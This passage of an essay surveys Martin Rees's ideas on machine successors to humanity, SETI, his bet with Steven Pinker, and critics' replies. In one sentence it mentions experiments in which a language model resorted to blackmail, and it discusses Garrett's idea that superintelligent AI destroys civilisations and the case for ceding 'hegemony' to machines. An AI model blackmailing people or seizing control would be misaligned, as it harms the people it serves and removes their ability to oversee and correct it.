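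In their 2023 *Scientific American* essay *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and Livio argue that natural selection tends to reward aggression, but that designed machines needn't be aggressive or want to expand. This could easily explain why one machine civilisation stays quiet. It is less convincing for a thousand civilisations, because a single one that chose to expand could fill the Galaxy in a small fraction of the Galaxy's age.

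Rees supports SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, although he rates its chance of success as "at best, a few percent". In the BBVA essay he praises Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year search to which the investor Yuri Milner committed $100 million. It uses large radio telescopes in West Virginia and Australia to look for signals that no natural source could produce because they are confined to a very narrow band of frequencies.

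Rees doubts that a successful search would find a message anyone could read. A signal would more likely be a by-product, or even a malfunction, of some enormously complicated machine. A deliberate message might look like noise, because efficient compression removes the predictable patterns that would show it to be artificial. Rees would therefore also look for industrial chemicals in the atmospheres of planets, tiny probes in our solar system, and Dyson spheres, vast structures built around a star to collect its light. A Dyson sphere would give off waste heat as infrared light. Looking for this heat may be the best way to find contemplative machines, because even a machine that sends no signals has to get rid of its heat.

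### If the Earth is alone

If searches for alien intelligence failed because there was none to find, Rees would see some compensation. The Earth "could be the most important place in the entire cosmos", he writes in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015). Humanity would then be significant despite the size of the universe. The Sun has about six billion years left, and any intelligence that later spreads through the Galaxy may have to come from the Earth. Human extinction this century could therefore leave the Galaxy without intelligent life, perhaps permanently. If others exist, our extinction would be just as bad for us, but they could still fill the Galaxy.

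Finding simple life elsewhere wouldn't settle whether we are alone in this sense. In a podcast interview reported in *Martin Rees* (Fox, 2026), Rees said that if such life is widespread, we might have evidence of it within ten or twenty years. He was much more cautious about intelligence, because the evolution of a technological species from simple organisms may have depended on several unlikely events. Finding microbes on a distant planet would make the origin of life look less like a fluke, but we would learn little about those later events.

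### From Wells to 2026

Rees quotes a 1902 lecture by the novelist H. G. Wells at London's Royal Institution. Wells said it was possible to believe that "all the past is but the beginning of a beginning", and he imagined descendants who would reach out their hands among the stars. He also feared that some disaster might end the human race first. Rees takes both the hope and the fear from Wells, but Wells described living descendants rather than machines.

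Others suggested a shift from biological to machine intelligence before Rees did. According to The Daily Beast, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev said in 1981 that humanity might become electronic in about a hundred years. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, an American research organisation, thinks that most of the intelligence in the universe is probably synthetic.

Rees set out much of his case in two 2015 essays, one on organic intelligence and one in Nautilus on robotic aliens. The Nautilus essay begins with a star whose irregular flickering led some people to wonder about alien structures, though astronomers later attributed it mainly to dust. In both essays, machines surpass people, and space suits their work better than Earth does. Neither essay includes settlers who redesign themselves on Mars.

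By 2017, in *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees was describing the settlers as the likely founders of the post-human era. They would have a motive to change themselves and would live beyond the reach of regulation, but his conclusion doesn't depend on them. If people on Earth build machines that can think and repair themselves, those machines could go into deep space even if no human had ever lived on Mars.

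Rees and the astronomy writer Donald Goldsmith made the case against publicly funded astronauts in their 2022 book, *The End of Astronauts*. The Scientific American essay followed a year later and focused on aliens. It ends by predicting that anything SETI might find won't be organic, won't have stayed on its home planet, and will have motives that humans won't understand. *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a similar proposal, that aliens have left exploration to superintelligent AI.

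In the 2026 interview that Fox reports, Rees still expected that humanity might give rise to post-humans living beyond the Earth. But he asked whether people would wipe themselves out through "misadventures in the next 100 years" before that could happen.

### Zombies and conscious machines

Rees thinks the value of this future depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they are what philosophers call zombies, beings that behave intelligently but have no conscious experience, he thinks the post-human future would be bleak. Machines might calculate and build across galaxies, but nobody would enjoy or even notice it. If they are conscious, he asks, "why should we not welcome the prospect of their future hegemony?"

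Rees and Livio argue that whether the machines are conscious affects how much their future is worth. They therefore reject the view that the question is only about words, like asking whether submarines swim. The answer also affects Rees's claim about a lonely Earth. If humanity is the only source of intelligence in the cosmos and all its successors are zombies, with no conscious experience, their spread adds no experience to the universe.

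Rees has changed his view on whether machines could be conscious. In his 2015 essay on organic intelligence he wrote that once robots could observe and interpret the world as well as people do, we would have "no more reason to disparage them as zombies" than to regard other people that way. On that view, a machine that behaves capably enough should be treated as conscious, and the worry about a bleak future largely disappears. In the 2018 book he treats consciousness as an open question. It may emerge in any sufficiently complex network, or it may belong only to the wet, organic brains of humans, apes and dogs, in which case even a machine that behaved exactly like a person would be a zombie.

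In the book, Rees only asks why we should not welcome conscious machines, but in their essays he and Livio say that we should. Daniel Faggella, who hosted the 2025 podcast interview *Martin Rees*, subtitled it "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which goes beyond what Rees wrote in the book. People could welcome conscious machines that spread through empty space without giving up anything on Earth, but stepping aside would mean giving up control of their own future.

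## How the book was received and where critics disagree

Most reviewers liked *On the Future*, but few of them wrote much about AI or post-human intelligence. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and recommended it to "anyone on Earth who cares about its future", but mentioned AI only in a list of technologies. In Foreword Reviews, Rebecca Foster praised its balance of concern and hope and did not discuss AI or post-humans. Cornwell (2018), extracted on CSER's website as *Financial Times reviews 'On The Future'*, admired Rees's "lightness of touch" with frightening subjects.

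The historian of science Matthew Stanley (2019) reviewed the book for Physics Today in *The perils of not thinking ahead*. He thought it was more about how badly people plan for the future than about predicting it. He was struck by Rees's modesty. Rees denies that scientific reasoning is an elite skill, and he wants the public, not just scientists, to decide how to use science. Stanley warned that such a short book leaves out much of the scientific detail. His review mentions humans and machines in space in only one clause.

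Brian Clegg, who reviews popular science books online, gave the book three stars and found it "rather bitty". He thought the pages on AI were the least effective and too optimistic, though he approved of Rees's doubts about self-driving cars. Both opinions look weaker now that AI and driverless taxis have advanced so far.

The praise on the book's cover and opening pages comes from endorsers, not reviewers. BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of On the Future by Martin Rees* lists the two separately, and the endorsers include Steven Pinker, who had bet against one of Rees's forecasts. In *An Excess of Reality*, a review of the paperback for The Philosopher, Leskanich found nothing original in the book and thought it didn't deserve three pages of such praise. He also thought Rees contradicted himself by calling for technological optimism while doubting that humanity could survive the worst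 that technology might bring. But the two views are compatible, because Rees is optimistic about what technology could do and pessimistic mostly about politics.

Some reviewers discussed the post-human chapters. Publishers Weekly summarised them as a story about workers freed by automation to explore space and change their bodies, although Rees expects only a few risk-takers to go to space. Whipple (2018), in *Sunday Times reviews 'On The Future'*, joked that humanity now had a good chance of surviving "to see our own obsolescence". Horgan discussed Rees alongside Stephen Hawking in *The Twilight of Science's High Priests*, a modified version of his Wall Street Journal review, and compared their books to relics of a more confident age. He included superintelligent machines and star-faring cyborgs among the ideas the two men shared.

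Rees replied that Horgan had been unfair to portray him as a triumphalist about fundamental physics. He also imagined an AI working out the consequences of string theory, which are too hard for any human mathematician, and getting numbers that matched the measured constants of nature. Rees thought physicists would probably then accept the theory, even if nobody could follow the calculation. This is compatible with his unease about opaque decisions in courts and hospitals, because physicists could check the AI's numbers against measurements, but nobody can check a prison sentence that way.

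Robin Hanson made the most detailed criticism in a post on Overcoming Bias, where he complained that Rees covers dozens of topics "just long enough to state his opinion", without detailed argument or analysis. Rees warns in the book that eminent old scientists often over-reach in other people's fields, and Hanson thought he seemed oblivious to the parallel. The Space Review's *Reviews* made a similar point. Hanson's complaint about missing argument is fair to the chapter on space, which says little about how settlers would become machines, but less fair to the discussion of particle accelerators, where Rees sets out his evidence.

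### The bet with Steven Pinker

Hanson was especially scornful of a forecast that Rees recalls in the book. In 2003, Rees put the chance of bioterror or bioerror causing a million deaths by 2020 at 50 percent, which is equivalent to about 4 percent a year, or one such disaster every 25 years on average. Hanson called the 50 percent estimate "crazy huge" and said that he and many others would have been happy to bet against it. He saw little evidence that individuals or small groups do more harm than they used to.

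Rees had posted the prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, and Pinker accepted the bet in 2017. Rees would win if bioterror or bioerror caused a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* reports that "bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not deaths that the pathogen caused indirectly. Rees gives the stake as $200, and later accounts give it as $400. The first figure is probably each side's stake and the second the total, because Long Bets requires at least $200 from each side. The winnings go to charity, according to the rules described in Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, which also sets out the minimum stake.

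The two men set out their reasons in a joint article for the New Statesman, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued that any extreme and specific event that has never happened before is unlikely. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees answered that a long run of gradual improvement can create false confidence, as it does in financial markets, where a sudden loss can wipe out years of gains.

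COVID-19 then easily passed the bet's threshold of a million casualties. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

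They later adopted a rule from a question about the origin of the virus on the forecasting site Metaculus. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, explained the rule in The Spectator in December 2024. Rees would win if, by the end of that year, two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley thought Rees deserved to win but expected him to lose, because most of the agencies had taken no position and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed.

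Metaculus resolved the question as "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won. Later that month, the CIA released an assessment that favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The assessment came too late to count, and the CIA was not one of the eleven agencies.

Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, wrote that winning the bet with Rees would not settle the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he was uncertain but put the probability of a laboratory leak, which would have made Rees right, at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak, but he told Ridley he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between America and China.

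The origin of COVID-19 makes a large difference to how Rees's forecast looks. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of such a disaster at 2 percent, against Rees's 50. If no such disaster happened, the result favours the sceptic by only about two to one, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 98 percent chance and Rees gave it 50. If COVID-19 was a bioerror, the result favours Rees by twenty-five to one. Hanson may still be right that 50 percent was too high, but the outcome of the bet is weak evidence for it.

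### Whether the change begins on Earth

Hanson also rejects Rees's view that post-human change will happen fastest away from Earth. People and companies are more productive when they are near many others, which economists call an agglomeration effect. Hanson therefore expects most activity to stay on Earth until the planet fills up and growth there has to slow. Enhancements that help a settler on Mars would also help people on Earth outcompete others. He suspects that Rees places the change in space to reassure readers who plan to stay on Earth.

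The distance to Mars supports Hanson's argument. A radio signal takes about three to twenty-two minutes to get there, depending on the planets' positions, so a settler could never have an ordinary conversation with a colleague on Earth. Even the city Musk wants to build would have a tiny population compared with Earth's, and many of its residents would have to work on maintaining the air supply.

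Rees could reply that the settlers needn't invent the techniques themselves. Laboratories on Earth could develop them, and settlers could be the first to use them because they would need them more and have no regulator to stop them. This is a good reply if regulation on Earth works, but Rees doubts that it will. He and Pinker warned in their joint article of the risk that if something can be done, "someone, somewhere, will do it." Someone in a private clinic on Earth could just as well be the first to use the techniques.

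In their joint article, Rees and Pinker also called genetic enhancement of humans a remote prospect. Raising a child's intelligence might mean inserting thousands of genes, each adding a tiny fraction of an IQ point and perhaps slightly raising the risk of epilepsy or brain cancer. Settlers on Mars would face the same difficulty, which suggests that the biological route to post-human intelligence would be slow there too.

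AI has advanced much faster than plans to send people to Mars. By December 2026, AI running in data centres on Earth had gone from mastering board games to writing much of programmers' code, while nobody had yet set out for Mars. Hawking's last book proposed a human landing by 2070. Good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months, and a developer can release several generations of AI models in that time.

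AI is developing first on Earth, as Hanson's argument implies. Rees may still be right that it will eventually develop furthest in space, which offers more energy and materials than one planet can. But people on Earth would then have to live with very capable machines long before any of those machines left.

This order of events is central to Michael Garrett's 2024 paper on AI and the Fermi question. He suggests that technological civilisations develop superintelligent AI before they can settle securely on more than one planet, and that the AI then destroys them. Software can improve quickly, whereas spaceflight needs enormous energy and new materials. Garrett proposes that such civilisations typically last less than 200 years. If one arose in the Galaxy every million years and lasted 200 years, the average number present at any time would be 0.0002, which would explain why SETI has found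 nothing.

Garrett's figure is a hypothesis, and the silence has other explanations, such as that intelligent life may hardly ever evolve. The silence therefore gives little reason to think that AI destroys civilisations. However, his point about timing doesn't depend on the silence. If dangerous AI arrives in the next few decades, a settlement on Mars will probably still need supplies from Earth, and so could not preserve humanity if the Earth were lost. Garrett wants governments to regulate AI quickly and also to speed up settlement. Regulation is more urgent, because it could help before any settlement could support itself.

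### Whether our successors would be like us

Rees points out that people still feel an affinity with the artists and writers of antiquity. He thinks genetic modification and cyborg technology could end this continuity by changing human nature. In a passage that Inside Higher Ed's review quotes, he says we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us. They might understand how we behaved, but only in an "algorithmic" way.

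Hanson replies that minds won't necessarily become alien just because they can be changed. He argues that minds and institutions have great inertia. Whoever introduces a change has to make it work with existing languages, laws, companies and families, and changes that fit will spread more easily, so he expects "a lot of resonance".

Rees and Hanson disagree less than they seem to. Rees says only that we can't be confident our successors will resemble us emotionally, while Hanson argues against the stronger claim that we can be confident they won't. As evidence, Hanson says that families, firms, cities and nations are fairly stable over decades, but Rees is writing about centuries.

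Small changes can add up over that time. If each generation keeps 95 percent of the emotional traits of the one before, 54 percent of the original traits remain after twelve human generations, or about 300 years. If engineers instead produce a new generation of machines every year, and each keeps 99 percent, only about 5 percent remain after 300 years. Hanson could object that the losses needn't accumulate, since each new generation might have to fit the same institutions. That objection would hold for as long as humans still ran those institutions.

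Today's AI gives each side some support. Language models learned from human writing, so they started from human ideas and ways of speaking, as Hanson's argument would suggest. But a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments has the algorithmic understanding Rees had in mind, and its predictions don't show that it feels anything. The blackmail experiments also showed that a model can violate a human norm it has learned.

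Rees is therefore right that nobody should count on resonance, but he goes too far if "zero" means that today's choices make no difference. If later machines inherit something from earlier ones, how people build the early machines could affect the later ones, though probably less with each generation.

### Whether to welcome them

In *Reasons to be cheerless*, published in the New Statesman, Ahuja (2018) objects to how calmly Rees contemplates human obsolescence. She quotes his remark that "the civilisation that supplants us" could achieve things beyond our understanding, and concludes that he has "no special affection for humanity" and sees people as just a stage in evolution.

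Rees and Livio, by contrast, would welcome conscious successors. The case for welcoming them is that experience matters whatever kind of body or machine has it, so if a machine can enjoy music or be curious about the stars, we shouldn't value its life less because it is made of silicon.

Hanson said that many people strongly disagree with Rees about this, and that Rees should have answered them. One reader tried to supply the missing argument in a comment under Hanson's post. The reader wrote that we are humans and like humans, and that there may be no room left for us if superior machines become too common. The reader concluded that people should keep machines powerless, with a possible exception for uploaded human minds because they resemble us.

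This argument identifies a real conflict of interest, but the reader spoke of keeping the machines "enslaved", and enslaving conscious beings would be a terrible wrong even if it kept humans safe. It would be better not to build such machines until people know how to live with them. The defence is also incomplete. If a machine's experiences matter as much as ours, we have reason to be glad it exists and to treat it well, but not to let it rule us. Rees's question is about welcoming the machines' "hegemony", or dominance, and that needs a further argument.

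Rees also says that human survival depends on AI on Earth staying "benevolent", and that he "certainly wouldn't wish for" rapid changes in humanity here. He can consistently say this and welcome successors in space if they add to what exists and take nothing from people already alive. Someone can be pleased that conscious machines are flourishing around another star and still object to machines that seize the Earth's farmland for solar panels. On this reading, Rees values both the machines' lives and living people's claim not to be pushed aside.

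But Rees can't reach this position just by adding up lives. If conscious machines count as much as people and a trillion of them might one day exist, raising the chance of that future by one percentage point adds an expected ten billion lives, more than the eight billion people now living. By that calculation, people should accept their own extinction to gain the extra percentage point. To avoid this conclusion, Rees needs a rule that a larger future population doesn't justify killing or subjugating people today. He could adopt one, since he leaves open how to count future people, but he doesn't state one.

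Where humans' machine successors develop also matters, because machines on distant worlds might rarely compete with people. If they develop on Earth first, as now seems likely, they will use the same land and electricity as people, who will have to decide how much control to give them. People would also not know whether the machines were conscious, which Rees called "a big uncertainty" in an NBC interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars*. If people gave up control to machines that turned out not to be conscious, they might be unable to take it back.
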